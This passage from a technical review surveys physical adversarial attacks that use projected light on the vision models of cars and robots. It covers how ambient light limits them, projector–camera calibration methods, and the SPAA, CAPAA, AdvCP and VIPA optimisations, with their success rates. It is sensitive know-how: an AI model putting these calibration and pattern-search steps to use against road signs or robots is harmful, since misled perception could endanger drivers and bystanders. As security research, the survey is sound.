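| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

At 120 lux, the attack exceeded 99% on every network except Mask R-CNN. With no projection, all the networks recognised the sign reliably at 180 lux, apart from a few misses by Lisa-CNN, so the baseline explains little of this. (For the two classifiers, Lovisotto and colleagues also report somewhat higher rates in their tests of defences, such as 69% for Lisa-CNN at 600 lux.)

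The light level at which the attack stops working depends on the model. Between 180 and 300 lux, the projector's share of the light on the sign fell only from 82% to 73%, but Mask R-CNN's error rate fell by 77 percentage points. Lisa-CNN was still almost always wrong at 440 lux. Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised a stop sign from a faint reflection in a window, or from its octagonal outline alone, which a pattern projected only inside the sign cannot change. It was also slower, taking about 300 milliseconds per image against 22 for YOLOv3.

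The failures in bright light occurred because the projector could produce too few colours for the optimisation to find a reliable pattern, even in simulation. The final loss on Gtsrb-CNN rose from 0.01 at 120 lux to 9.12 at 600 lux, and on YOLOv3 from 0.09 to 1.80. The colour model was not the cause, since its predictions were off by less than 1% per channel at every light level. Its fit was best at 600 lux, probably because a weaker projection leaves less variation to predict. A stronger projector might therefore have fixed the failures, but better calibration would not have.

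The team tested the attack on a private road shortly before sunset in early October, with the sign mounted 2 metres high and the projector about 2 metres in front of it. The phone filmed from inside a car that approached at 10 to 15 km/h with its headlights on. At about 120 lux, the attack succeeded in 100% of frames on both classifiers and in over 77% on both detectors, from 18 metres away until the sign left the picture at about 7 metres. The patterns had been computed indoors at 120 lux, and their success outdoors suggests that the light level matters more than the other differences between the two places. The ordinary headlights added little light compared with the projector, but the team expects high beams to weaken the attack.

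SLAP also tests defences, and training the classifiers on perturbed images stopped many of the attacks. All four networks are old. Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN date from 2017 and take images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and YOLOv3 dates from 2018. The table is therefore good evidence of how quickly an attack weakens as ambient light increases, but weaker evidence of how often one would fool a current model.

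### Newer tests in brighter light

Later projector studies have not gone far beyond these light levels. *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Yan and Liu, 2024) used a similar colour model to hide a one-tenth scale car, which has a curved surface, from YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN. A 3,000-lumen projector lit the car from 1.5 to 2.5 metres away. The study reported the share of frames without a detected car, averaged over viewing angles, and included a baseline with no attack.

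| Ambient light | YOLOv3, no attack | YOLOv3, attack | Mask R-CNN, no attack | Mask R-CNN, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 0% | 59% | 26% | 46% |
| 200 lux | 0% | 31% | 30% | 36% |
| 500 lux | 0% | 23% | 25% | 18% |

The paper's headline figure of 100% applies only to YOLOv3 at 100 lux, seen nearly straight on from 1.5 to 2 metres. Against Mask R-CNN, the attack raised the miss rate by 20 percentage points at 100 lux and by 6 at 200 lux. At 500 lux, Mask R-CNN missed the car less often under attack than without it.

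Zhou and colleagues treat the distances as equivalent to 15 to 25 metres for a full-sized car. That conversion is right for the car's apparent size in the camera image, but not for the light required. A car ten times as long and ten times as tall has a hundred times the area, so lighting it to the same illuminance would take about 300,000 lumens.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected altered vehicle pictures and photographed them in near-darkness to maximise contrast. The detectors missed every vehicle in a small sample. This shows that the patterns survive a projector and a camera, but not how they would fare in a lit street.

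*SwitchPatch* (2025) includes a rare comparison across times of day, although with a coloured flashlight instead of a projector. The researchers stuck a printed patch on a stop sign. The patch was meant to have no effect in ordinary light, hide the sign from a detector under one coloured light, and make the detector misclassify it as a traffic light under another. They counted the attack as a success only when all three happened.

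| Time | Sign recognised without coloured light | Sign hidden | Sign relabelled | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 pm | 97.4% | 20.3% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| About 5 pm (twilight) | 83.8% | 96.7% | 58.8% | 48.7% |
| About 8 pm | 7.0% | 73.1% | 50.0% | 3.6% |

In the afternoon, sunlight washed out the flashlight. At 8 pm there was far less ambient light, but the overall rate was still low because the detector rarely recognised the sign even without an attack. Darkness therefore also makes an attack harder to measure, because a network that would have missed the sign anyway will appear to have been fooled.

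*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) tested an attack that worked in brighter conditions, using fluorescent ink that is nearly invisible on a sign until an ultraviolet lamp, 2 metres away in the tests, makes it glow. A car's own camera filmed the sign, and a computer ran the networks on the video. As ambient light rose from 200 to 3,000 lux, the success rate for hiding a sign from YOLOv3 fell from 92% to 31%. At 3,000 lux, the attack still misled ResNet-50, a classifier, in 84% of frames and made YOLOv3 see a stop sign on a blank board in 90%. How much light an attack needs thus depends on its goal, since hiding a real sign requires overcoming all the features that identify it, and a blank board has none. Even 3,000 lux is only a sixth of SLAP's figure for a sunny day.

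A phantom also needs less light than a computed pattern. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) projected speed-limit signs onto a white screen and drove past with a commercial driver-assistance unit, 20 times for each hour of the day. The unit accepted some signs at every hour, but most often in the evening and at night. It also accepted signs in the wrong colours, including a black-and-white one, but rejected signs of the wrong shape. A phantom has to be bright enough for its outline and digits to stand out, and a white screen is the best possible surface for it. A computed pattern on a red sign needs particular colours, which ambient light removes first.

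### What the camera's automatic settings do

Most cameras adjust their exposure to the ambient light. The webcam in SLAP shortened its exposure from 33 milliseconds at 120 lux to 9 milliseconds at 600 lux, so a fivefold rise in ambient light increased the total light collected by only about a third. The projector's share of that light still falls as ambient light rises, but auto-exposure affects the attack in other ways.

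Too much projector light can spoil the pattern in a dim scene. With 800 lux of projected white on top of 120 lux of room light, the sign receives 7.7 times as much light as before. If the camera sets its exposure by the darker surroundings, every part of the sign that previously had pixel values above 101 out of 255 reaches the maximum and loses its detail. OPAD failed at ISO 3200 for the same reason. Too much light is easier to fix than too little, because the attacker can dim the projector.

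Overexposure helps an attack that needs only a bright blob. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tested a spinning bar of infrared LEDs in front of real traffic signs, filmed by a camera with no infrared filter. On camera, the LEDs traced a bright disc that people cannot see. In a night test with car headlights, the camera raised its exposure and the glare spread further than in indoor daytime lighting. At 5 metres, the share of frames in which the classifier ResNet-50 misread a 30 km/h sign rose from 3% in the daytime test to 100% in the night test. For another classifier, ConvNeXt, it rose from 4% to 88%.

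Exposure time also matters when the light changes quickly. The spinning bar draws a complete shape only if the exposure lasts long enough. In bright daylight, exposures are so short that the motor would have had to turn extremely fast, so the researchers ran no tests in those conditions. At night, a split disc used in place of the full one lost its shape at 15 and 20 metres, and its success rate against ConvNeXt on a stop sign fell from 97% or more to under 8%.

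The attack in *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) needs a short exposure. It uses a flickering lamp and a camera with a rolling shutter, which records an image row by row, so the flicker becomes stripes. Longer exposures blurred the stripes away, but at 1/2000 of a second, physical attacks produced the intended label 84% of the time. Bright surroundings would make a camera shorten its exposure, but they would also reduce the lamp's share of the light.

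Attackers can also target auto-exposure, since a bright light can make a camera darken the rest of the picture. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (2023) describes an earlier attack by Man and colleagues, who shone light at the camera and exploited both exposure control and reflections inside the lens. Their attack was more sensitive to ambient light, however, and hard to carry out against a moving camera.

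White balance rescales the red, green and blue channels to make the scene's overall colour neutral. A large patch of red light may therefore lead the camera to reduce red across the whole picture, which cancels part of the attacker's tint and tints the unlit areas the opposite colour. Differences between neighbouring cells of a pattern survive better, because every pixel in a channel gets the same correction. White balance also makes the specific result of an attack hard to predict. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, the stop sign's red looked different in the real photographs than in the simulation, partly because of white balance. The attack still caused errors, but the most common wrong labels changed.

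Auto-exposure and auto-white-balance do not protect a robot on their own. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) reports tests in which a coloured spotlight shone on the workspace of a robot arm whose two cameras had both adjustments switched on throughout. With the vision-language-action model SmolVLA in control, the arm completed a pick-and-place task in 67.5% of 40 trials under normal light and in none under the spotlight. With π0.5, another model, the rate fell from 77.5% to 25%. The team did not repeat the trials with the adjustments off, so the results do not show whether the adjustments helped a little or made things worse.

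Sensor noise and lag affect the attacker's preparation as well as the attack. In dim light, a camera amplifies its signal, and the amplified noise makes pixels flicker even in a still scene. To reduce this noise, Lovisotto's team took the median of 10 consecutive frames for each colour they measured. During the attack, the robot's network receives one noisy frame at a time. Cells of uniform colour help because the noise partly averages out across each cell, but on a sign 25 pixels wide, each cell in SLAP's 25 by 25 grid covers only one pixel.

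The webcam also took several frames to settle after the projected colour changed. The team inserted 10 frames without projection between colours to keep one measurement from affecting the next. Because of this lag, the first frames of a brief flash may not contain the intended colours. This should affect phantoms less, and the projected signs in *MobilBye* needed to appear for only 100 milliseconds. Shorter flashes failed, probably because of the camera's frame rate.

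### Where robots work in dim enough light

Homes are easily dim enough for a projector attack for much of the day. Living rooms typically have 50 to 200 lux in the evening, and an attacker targeting a robot arm at a table needs to light only a small area. In a 200-lux room, a 2,000-lumen projector covering one square metre supplies 91% of the light on that area, a larger share than SLAP had in its best conditions. A table beside a sunny window can receive well over 1,000 lux, where the same projector would supply at most two thirds of the light.

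Warehouse aisles are typically lit at 100 to 300 lux, about as dim as SLAP's lecture hall, but a mobile robot sees a much larger scene. A 3,000-lumen projector covering 4 by 6 metres of floor adds 125 lux, which is 38% of the total where the ambient light is 200 lux. SLAP had already largely stopped working on three of its four networks at a higher share than that. A pattern on a single box or label would need far less light, though it would fill less of the robot's view. Factory benches and packing stations are often lit at 500 lux or more, which makes them even harder to attack.

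On roads, SLAP (Lovisotto et al.) considers the attack feasible below about 400 lux, which means near sunrise and sunset or on dark, overcast days. At sunset under an overcast sky, the ambient light is only about 40 lux. Later at night, nearly all the light on the sign comes from the projector and the approaching car's headlights. Road signs have a retroreflective coating that sends light back towards its source, so headlight beams return mostly to the car and its camera, while much of a roadside projector's light should return to the projector. SLAP's patterns still worked at dusk with low beams on, at distances of 7 to 18 metres. None of these projector studies measured a computed pattern on a full-sized sign at night with high beams on.

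## Calibration: matching projector, scene and camera

Even with a projector bright enough for the scene, an attack achieves little if the pattern lands in the wrong place or has the wrong colours. Geometric calibration maps projector pixels to camera pixels, and photometric calibration predicts the colour the camera records for a given projected colour. Attackers take most of their methods for both from projection mapping.

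### Where each projector pixel lands

For a flat target, such as a road sign or the side of a box, one formula covers every pixel. A homography maps the projector pixel $(x, y)$ to the camera pixel $(u, v)$:

$$u = \frac{h_1x + h_2y + h_3}{h_7x + h_8y + 1}, \qquad v = \frac{h_4x + h_5y + h_6}{h_7x + h_8y + 1}$$

The shared denominator accounts for perspective, which makes distant parts of the surface look smaller. Each matched pair of points gives two equations, so four pairs are enough to find the eight unknowns.

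Suppose a projector shows a picture of 800 by 600 pixels on a flat panel whose right side is turned away from the camera. The camera sees the left corners of the picture at (100, 60) and (100, 300) and the right corners at (300, 100) and (300, 260). Solving the equations gives

$$u = \frac{0.4375x + 100}{1 + x/1600}, \qquad v = \frac{0.1125x + 0.4y + 60}{1 + x/1600}$$

The centre of the projector's picture, (400, 300), therefore lands at (220, 180). If the picture were stretched evenly between its corners, the centre would land at (200, 180), 20 camera pixels away. In a pattern 25 cells wide, like the one in SLAP, a cell would cover 8 camera pixels on average, so this error would put the middle of the pattern two and a half cells out of place.

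If neighbouring cells have unrelated colours, shifting the pattern sideways by half a cell leaves about half of its effect on a linear classifier, and shifting it by a whole cell leaves none on average. Smooth patterns tolerate larger shifts.

A curved or uneven target needs a separate match for each pixel, which structured light provides. The projector shows a series of black-and-white stripe patterns, and the sequence of light and dark at a camera pixel identifies the projector column that lights it. Ten patterns can distinguish 1,024 columns, and ten more do the same for the rows. The stripes usually follow a Gray code, a numbering in which neighbouring columns differ in only one digit, so a misread digit at the edge of a stripe shifts the match by only one column. In *DeProCams*, Huang and Ling (2020) put the number of images required at 42. That would be the twenty patterns, the same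 twenty with black and white swapped, one fully white image and one fully black image.

If the positions of the projector and camera are known, each match also gives the depth of the surface, and the depth in turn gives the match:

$$\mathbf{x}_s = d\,K_c^{-1}\bar{\mathbf{x}}_c, \qquad \bar{\mathbf{x}}_p = K_p\,[R\,|\,\mathbf{t}]\,\bar{\mathbf{x}}_s$$

The first equation gives the surface point $\mathbf{x}_s$ at depth $d$ along the line of sight from camera pixel $\mathbf{x}_c$. The second gives the projector pixel $\mathbf{x}_p$ that points there. $K_c$ and $K_p$ describe the two lenses, $R$ and $\mathbf{t}$ describe the projector's rotation and position relative to the camera, and the bars mark coordinates with an added 1. Two camera pixels can map to the same projector pixel when one surface is behind another from the projector's viewpoint, and only the surface nearer the projector receives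 the light.

Structured light requires the camera to see the projector's light directly. In Huang and Ling's tests, it found no correct matches in shadows, highlights or mirror reflections.

### The light transport matrix

The colour models in OPAD and SLAP assume that a single projector pixel lights each camera pixel. Blur breaks this assumption, and so does light that bounces from one object onto another. The light transport matrix does without it. Sen, Chen and colleagues (2005), in *Dual Photography*, write

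$$c = Tp$$

where $p$ lists the brightness of every projector pixel and $c$ lists that of every camera pixel, after subtracting a photograph taken while the projector shows black. Column $j$ of $T$ is the photograph that the camera would take if only projector pixel $j$ were on. Any projected picture is a sum of single pixels, so the matrix predicts the photograph for every possible pattern, including shadows, reflections and light bent by glass. It also gives an attacker the gradient directly, because each entry of $T$ is the change in one camera pixel per unit of change in one projector pixel.

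The matrix is hard to measure because, at ordinary resolutions, it has about a million rows and a million columns. For one scene with a glass bottle, Sen's team calculated that lighting the projector's pixels one at a time would take almost 11 days and produce 5.4 terabytes of data. Their faster method lights the whole picture, splits it into four blocks, and keeps splitting the blocks whose light reaches the camera. It lights several blocks at once, as long as no camera pixel receives light from more than one of them. With this method, the bottle scene took 3,397 patterns and 136 minutes, while three simpler scenes took 352 to 501 patterns and 14 to 19 minutes. Hackaday's *Light Transport and Constructing Images From a Projector's Point of View* (2025) describes a hobbyist's version that uses binary-coded pictures and needs 17 exposures.

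Scenes that scatter light widely, such as those with wax or facing walls, slow the method down because the projector then has to light most blocks one at a time. The matrix is also in units of light, so the user first has to measure how the projector and camera convert signals into light and back. Huang and Ling note that changing the projector's brightness, contrast or colour profile means repeating that measurement.

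### Learning both mappings from photographs

Neural models replace most of this measuring with training. Huang and Ling's DeProCams learns from projected pictures paired with the resulting photographs. It stores a depth for every camera pixel and uses these depths to warp the projected picture into the camera's view. A convolutional network then turns the warped picture and a rough estimate of the shading into a predicted photograph. Training adjusts the depths and the network together to make the predictions match the photographs.

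In tests on 23 scenes, DeProCams had a typical prediction error of about 12 levels out of 255 with 50 training pairs and about 10 with 500. Its average depth error fell from 8.6 to 2.5 millimetres, compared with 1.1 millimetres for structured light. With 50 pairs, it predicted directly lit areas about as well as a separate colour fit for every pixel, which also needed the 42 structured-light images. DeProCams did much better over the whole picture, because the per-pixel fit left shadows and reflections black.

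In projection mapping, a viewer might not notice an error of 10 levels, but the changes in a subtle attack can be just as small. An attacker who relies on a calibration model with this error therefore needs a pattern that still works when the result is off by that much.

### SPAA: attacking through the model

*SPAA*, by the same two researchers, searches for a projector picture $x'$ that makes classifier $f$ choose the target class $t$ while barely changing the photograph:

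$$\arg\max_i f_i\left(\pi(x', l, s)\right) = t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left\|\pi(x', l, s) - \pi(x_0, l, s)\right\|_2 < \epsilon$$

Here $\pi$ is the process of projecting and photographing, $l$ is the ambient light, $s$ is the scene, and $x_0$ is a plain mid-grey picture. Optimisation needs the gradient of $\pi$, but $\pi$ is a physical process with no formula to differentiate. The projector picture has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values. At the team's speed of about 0.36 seconds per photograph, testing each value separately would take nearly 20 hours per optimisation step.

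SPAA therefore replaces $\pi$ with PCNet, a neural project-and-capture model made up of WarpingNet and ShadingNet. WarpingNet handles geometry by shifting and stretching the projected picture to fit the camera's view, bending it smoothly, and then making small local corrections. ShadingNet handles colour by combining the bent picture with a photograph of the scene under grey projector light and a mask of the areas that the projector lights directly. SPAA makes the mask from photographs of the scene under two shifted checkerboards, because directly lit points switch between bright and dark while shadowed points hardly change. Each scene needs its own PCNet, which took 500 image pairs, three minutes of capture, and six and a half minutes of training on three graphics cards.

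The search starts from the grey picture and runs for 50 rounds. In each round, PCNet predicts the photograph and the classifier scores it. One of two things then happens:

- If the target's probability is below 0.9, or the predicted change is smaller than a set minimum, the program changes the pattern to raise that probability.
- Otherwise, it changes the pattern to bring the photograph closer to the one under grey light.

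At the end, the program keeps the successful pattern with the smallest change. Although the attack is meant to be subtle, it requires a minimum size of change to leave a margin for PCNet's errors. Huang and Ling also tried minimising a weighted sum of the two goals, but alternating between them worked better.

Huang and Ling tested SPAA on 13 scenes with objects such as a soccer ball, a bucket and a bottle of lotion, about 1.5 metres from the projector and camera. In each scene, they ran ten targeted attacks and one untargeted attack against each of three ImageNet classifiers from 2014 and 2015. They compared SPAA with two other methods. The two-step method computed a perturbation digitally, then used a network trained on the same photographs to find a projector picture that would reproduce it. The other was Nichols and Jasper's search for a single coloured square, which uses no model. Huang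 and Ling enlarged the square to 41 by 41 pixels because a single pixel never succeeded at this resolution.

| Method | Measured change ($L_2$) | Targeted success: Inception v3 / ResNet-18 / VGG-16 | Untargeted success: same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA, minimum change 5 | 6.3–6.6 | 41.5% / 73.1% / 69.2% | 84.6% / 100% / 100% |
| SPAA, minimum change 7 | 7.6–8.1 | 67.7% / 92.3% / 83.1% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
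| SPAA, minimum change 11 | 11.2–11.8 | 76.9% / 97.7% / 94.6% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Two-step method | 7.4–7.7 | 20.0% / 40.8% / 33.8% | 84.6% / 100% / 100% |
| Single square, no model | 8.0–8.4 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 15.4% / 7.7% / 23.1% |

With changes of about the same size, SPAA's targeted success rate was more than double that of the two-step method on two classifiers and more than triple on the third. Both methods use a learned model, so the gain comes largely from including the model in the optimisation, where it rules out changes that the projector cannot make. For untargeted attacks, the two-step method was nearly as good as SPAA. The single-square attack could lower the classifier's confidence but almost never raised the score of a chosen class. It took 33 minutes for one scene and three classifiers, while SPAA took 10 minutes including capture and training.

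The mask also helped. Removing it, along with the rough shading estimate computed from it, raised PCNet's average prediction error from 10.5 to 12.0 on the table's scale. These tests used strongly coloured pictures, so errors for subtle patterns are probably smaller.

SPAA's claim to stealth needs qualification because it measures the change from a scene that the projector already lights in grey, which leaves out the visible effect of switching the projector on. By a measure of structural similarity between images, the two-step method altered the scene less than SPAA did at similar $L_2$ sizes. The experiment also favoured the attacker, who had full access to the classifiers and used one stationary camera both to train PCNet and to test the patterns.

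### Models that predict new viewpoints

DeProCams and PCNet predict what a camera sees from only one position. GS-ProCams, by Deng and colleagues, removes this limit with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged discs and draws them as they would appear from any angle. GS-ProCams adds an albedo and a roughness to each disc's usual position, orientation, size and opacity. Training fits all of these jointly with the projector's power, gamma and blur.

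The team photographed each scene from 25 viewpoints under six projected images. Software used one of them, a speckle pattern, to locate the projector and each camera position without checkerboard calibration. A black image captured the ambient light, and four ordinary textured images showed how the surface responds to the projector.

On seven indoor scenes, GS-ProCams had a typical error of about 13 levels out of 255 at viewpoints not used in training. This was slightly better than DeProCams and DPCS, the path-tracing simulator, even though both were refitted at every viewpoint. Reducing the training viewpoints from 25 to 4, with the same total number of textured pictures, hardly changed the result, but two viewpoints were clearly too few. Leaving out the blur raised the error to about 16 levels. An attacker can use one fitted model to test a pattern from many angles, as *VIPA* does with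 18 viewpoints.

| Model | What it needs first | Photographs | Time | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homography with a colour fit, as in SLAP | A flat target and four matched points | 27 plain colours | Under 2 minutes to film, under 2 to fit | Curved surfaces, blur, light bouncing between objects |
| Light transport matrix (Sen and colleagues) | Measured response curves of projector and camera | 352–3,397 patterns, several exposures each | 14–136 minutes in all | Changed projector settings, movement; widely scattered light makes it slow |
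| DeProCams (Huang and Ling) | Positions of projector and camera | 50–500 | Up to 3 minutes to capture, 5 to train | A moved camera; less accurate on wax and frosted glass |
| PCNet (*SPAA*) | A grey-lit photograph and a mask | 500 | 3 minutes to capture, 6.5 to train | A moved camera, changed ambient light |
| GS-ProCams (Deng and colleagues) | Access to the target from many sides | 150 | 10.5 minutes to train | Glass, very shiny surfaces, movement, changed lighting |

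### Timing

A projector takes time to display a picture, and a camera takes time to deliver a photograph. Without a delay between projecting and photographing, a photograph may show the previous pattern, and the model would learn from mismatched pairs. Huang and Ling waited 200 milliseconds, as does *VIPA*. In Huang and Ling's setup, a full capture took about 360 milliseconds.

Short exposures can also distort the recorded colours. Many DLP projectors show red, green and blue one after another through a spinning colour wheel, and a camera with a short exposure records only part of the cycle. Sen's team had to keep exposures at about 1/30 of a second or longer for this reason. During an attack, however, the robot's camera sets the exposure. If the wheel completes 120 cycles a second, a 2-millisecond exposure covers about a quarter of a cycle and may record mostly one colour, regardless of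 the calibration. Projectors with three LCD panels, like the one in VIPA, avoid the problem because they show all three colours at once.

### When something moves

A calibration describes a single arrangement of projector, object, camera and light. If the camera moves, the pattern stays where it was on the object, and the camera sees it from a new angle, as it would a sticker. If the object or projector moves, the pattern slides across the surface. Turning a projector by one degree shifts its picture by 3.5 centimetres on a sign 2 metres away. SLAP's pattern had cells 2.4 centimetres wide, so this would misplace it by about one and a half cells. In the VIPA experiments, the object had to stay still from the first photograph to the final projection, and even slight movement often forced the team to start again.

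Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAPAA*, tested SPAA's patterns after moving the camera. They trained PCNet at one camera position, then photographed the projected patterns from that position, from 15 and 30 degrees to either side, and with the focal length changed by 5 millimetres in each direction. Across ten objects and all seven camera settings, the patterns caused a wrong label in 64.7% of cases on average, from 51.4% for the subtlest patterns to 75.7% for the strongest. SPAA's original tests had reached nearly 100%, though with different objects. In a smaller but direct comparison, using a teddy bear and four classifiers, the success rate was 35.9% at the original position and 15.3% across several positions. In VIPA's tests from unseen viewpoints, untargeted attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time and targeted ones only 7.2%.

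The untargeted figures probably include some errors that the classifiers would have made from the new angle anyway. Targeted attacks, which must force a chosen label, are harder, and they lost most of their effect at the new angle. Li and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the background. SPAA spreads its pattern over the whole scene, so when the camera moves, part of the patterned background may be hidden behind the object or fall outside the frame.

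Changing light makes a calibration less accurate even if nothing moves. In a physical model such as OPAD's, ambient light is a separate term, so one new photograph taken while the projector shows black would update it. PCNet learns the colours of a scene under one lighting condition, and *SPAA* lists sensitivity to ambient light as a limitation. After sunset, daylight roughly halves every five minutes, so the light on a street could fall to about a quarter of its initial level during SPAA's ten minutes of preparation.

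### What calibration asks of the attacker

A SPAA-style attack requires the projector to be in its final position and a camera to be where the robot's camera will be. The scene must stay unchanged for about ten minutes. For three of those minutes, the projector flashes 500 colourful pictures onto the target, which anyone nearby would notice even if the final pattern is subtle. GS-ProCams requires photographs from many sides of the object. These conditions are easy to meet in a laboratory because the same people control the projector, the camera and the scene.

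The real-world setting closest to laboratory conditions is probably a fixed robot arm at a workbench, where an insider could capture the scene after hours. Even there, the arm moves objects, casts shadows and may carry its own camera. At a road sign, the projector and target can stay fixed, but the camera is in a passing car, and the attacker cannot know the camera's exact position or settings beforehand.

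An attacker could instead calibrate somewhere else. The best evidence that this can work comes from SLAP, whose indoor patterns also worked on an outdoor sign and with a different camera. SLAP's colour model contains no positions, so it can be reused on another sign made of the same material under similar light. PCNet's predictions depend on the position of every pixel in one scene, and an attacker could hardly build an exact enough copy of that scene. Bold patterns on standardised objects are therefore much easier to prepare in advance than subtle ones on arbitrary objects.

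## Making one pattern work across viewpoints and models

SPAA computes its pattern for one camera position and one classifier. But a robot's camera moves, and an attacker often does not know which model processes its images, so a practical pattern has to work across viewpoints and models.

### Why a fitted pattern fails elsewhere

A new viewpoint changes where each part of the pattern lands in the image. On a flat surface seen from 50 degrees to one side, each cell looks only 64% as wide as it does from straight ahead, so a cell that was three pixels wide now covers about two, although the attacker chose its colour for the original three. Objects in the way and glossy surfaces can weaken the pattern further.

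Different models respond differently to the same pixel changes. The toy classifier described earlier added up 150,528 inputs, and shifting each input by one level raised its probability for "speed limit" from 12% to 98%. Suppose a second classifier has the same starting total and weights of the same size, but its weights have the same sign as the first classifier's at only 60% of the inputs. The same perturbation raises the total at 60% of the inputs and lowers it at 40%, which leaves a fifth of the original effect. The probability rises only to 31%, so the attack fails.

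The attacker could shift every input by two levels, which brings the second classifier to 59% but makes the pattern more visible. Alternatively, the attacker could compute one perturbation for both classifiers, using the shared sign wherever they agree and favouring each classifier at half of the remaining inputs. This keeps 60% of the full effect on both, and a one-level shift then brings each to 82%.

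A surrogate is a model used in place of an unknown target model, and an attack transfers if it also works on the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, lists combining several surrogates as an effective way to improve transfer.

### One colour instead of a pattern: AdvCP

AdvCP, by Hu and colleagues, projects a coloured beam with no fine detail. A four-sided beam needs only twelve numbers (eight for its corners, three for its colour and one for its intensity), whereas SPAA has to set 196,608 values. With so few numbers to set, an AdvCP attacker can search without gradients.

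Hu's team used particle swarm optimisation, which starts with a group of random candidates. For each candidate $\theta_i$, the program blends the beam into a photograph, applies random changes in brightness, position and colour (the EOT step), and records the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Every candidate then moves:

$$v_i \leftarrow \omega v_i + c_1 r_1(\theta_{i,\text{best}} - \theta_i) + c_2 r_2(\theta_{\text{best}} - \theta_i), \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + v_i$$

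Each particle in the search keeps most of its previous motion $v_i$ ($\omega$ is 0.9) and moves towards the best settings it has found and the best that the whole group has found. The numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random, while $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the strength of the two pulls. The search stops when the classifier first gives a wrong label. The average number of queries (images submitted to the model) ranged from 94 to 273 across seven classifiers.

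In the physical tests, the beam covered the whole object. A uniform colour has no cells that could be misplaced, and on a matte surface it looks much the same from every side. Hu and colleagues found that the attack still worked on an outdoor stop sign from different angles.

The price is visibility. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the success rate in simulation rose steeply with the beam's intensity:

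| Intensity | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 24.6% | 46.1% | 74.1% | 90.4% | 97.5% |

Hu and colleagues argue that people in a city would take the beam for ordinary coloured light, whereas an irregular pattern like OPAD's would make them suspicious. They support this plausible claim with example pictures but did not test it on observers. AdvCP also gives the attacker less control, because its search lowers confidence in the correct label without aiming for a particular wrong one.

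The colour cast transfers well between models. The team tested images that had fooled ResNet-50 on seven other classifiers. The simulated images fooled them between 52.9% (ResNet-101) and 82.5% (AlexNet) of the time, and photographs of real projections did so between 91.3% and 100% of the time. Some of these errors are not caused by the attack, since AlexNet mislabelled 20% of the original photographs with no beam. The rates for real projections are all multiples of 1/23, which suggests a set of about 23 photographs. Still, there is good reason to expect transfer, because an object lit in magenta differs from most training photographs, whichever network processes the image.

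### Several classifiers at once: CAPAA

CAPAA, by Li and colleagues, returns to subtle patterns. It keeps SPAA's project-and-capture model, PCNet, and its alternation between strengthening the attack and hiding it. The main change is a loss that covers several classifiers. For an untargeted attack, this loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \omega_k\, z_y^{(k)}$$

where $z_y^{(k)}$ is the raw score that classifier $k$ gives the correct label $y$, and $\omega_k$ is that classifier's weight. Lowering the sum pushes all the classifiers away from the correct label together.

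Targeted attacks need a wider safety margin. When Li's team tried to get a teddy bear classified as a "rooster", small errors in projection could produce "hen" instead. The team therefore divided the scores by a temperature $T$ before converting them into probabilities. If the target leads its closest rival by 5 points, its probability with $T = 1$ is 99.3%, which leaves little for the optimisation to improve. With $T = 5$, the probability is only 73%, so the optimisation keeps widening the lead.

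CAPAA also concentrates the pattern on the object, leaving less of it in the background, where camera movement can hide it. It uses Grad-CAM++ to map the image regions that contribute most to each classifier's label, averages these maps, and multiplies the gradient by the average.

Li and colleagues tested the patterns on ten objects with seven camera settings and three classifiers (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and Inception v3). The table shows untargeted attack success averaged over four strengths, and the colour difference from the unattacked scene at the highest strength.

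| Method | Success rate | Colour difference |
|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 64.7% | 4.63 |
| CAPAA, separate pattern for each classifier | 61.8% | 3.92 |
| CAPAA without the attention maps | 82.0% | 4.66 |
| CAPAA | 82.0% | 3.83 |

The attention maps made the pattern less visible but did not raise the success rate, so the gain of about 20 percentage points came from the joint loss. However, the gain may have little to do with camera movement. CAPAA's success rates fit 210 trials at each strength (ten objects, seven settings and three classifiers). The rates for SPAA and the separate patterns fit 630 trials but not 210, which suggests that each of their patterns was also tested on the two classifiers it was not designed for. If so, the gap mostly reflects how badly a pattern designed for one classifier transfers to another.

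The joint loss helped much less against classifiers outside the sum. On four of these, CAPAA's patterns succeeded 29.3% (Swin Transformer) to 58.2% (MobileNetV3) of the time, only 2 to 4 points more often than SPAA's. Nor was the problem solved when the sum included a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides the image into small tiles and relates them to one another. In a test with a teddy bear, the pattern fooled this network 75% of the time from the original camera position, but only 15% of the time across several positions.

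### Eighteen viewpoints at once: VIPA

CAPAA still computes its loss at a single camera position. *VIPA*, a later method, adds the missing average over viewpoints. It replaces PCNet with GS-ProCams, the simulator that predicts the camera image from any angle, and fits it to photographs from 18 positions. The untargeted loss then becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\omega_k\, z_{y_k}^{(k)}\left(\hat{I}_{x',v_i}\right)$$

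where $\hat{I}_{x',v_i}$ is the simulated photograph from viewpoint $v_i$ when the projector shows the picture $x'$. For targeted attacks, VIPA uses the same temperature method as CAPAA.

Each classifier has its own correct label $y_k$, because a classifier may call the same clock a "wall clock" from one side and an "analog clock" from another. The program therefore takes the label that the classifier gives most often across the 18 views. A targeted attack then runs as follows:

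1. The projector picture starts as uniform grey.
2. The simulator renders the scene from all 18 viewpoints.
3. The program measures the average change from the grey-lit scene. It also finds the lowest probability that any classifier gives the target label from any viewpoint.
4. If this probability is below a threshold, or the average change is below a set minimum, the program alters the picture to strengthen the attack.
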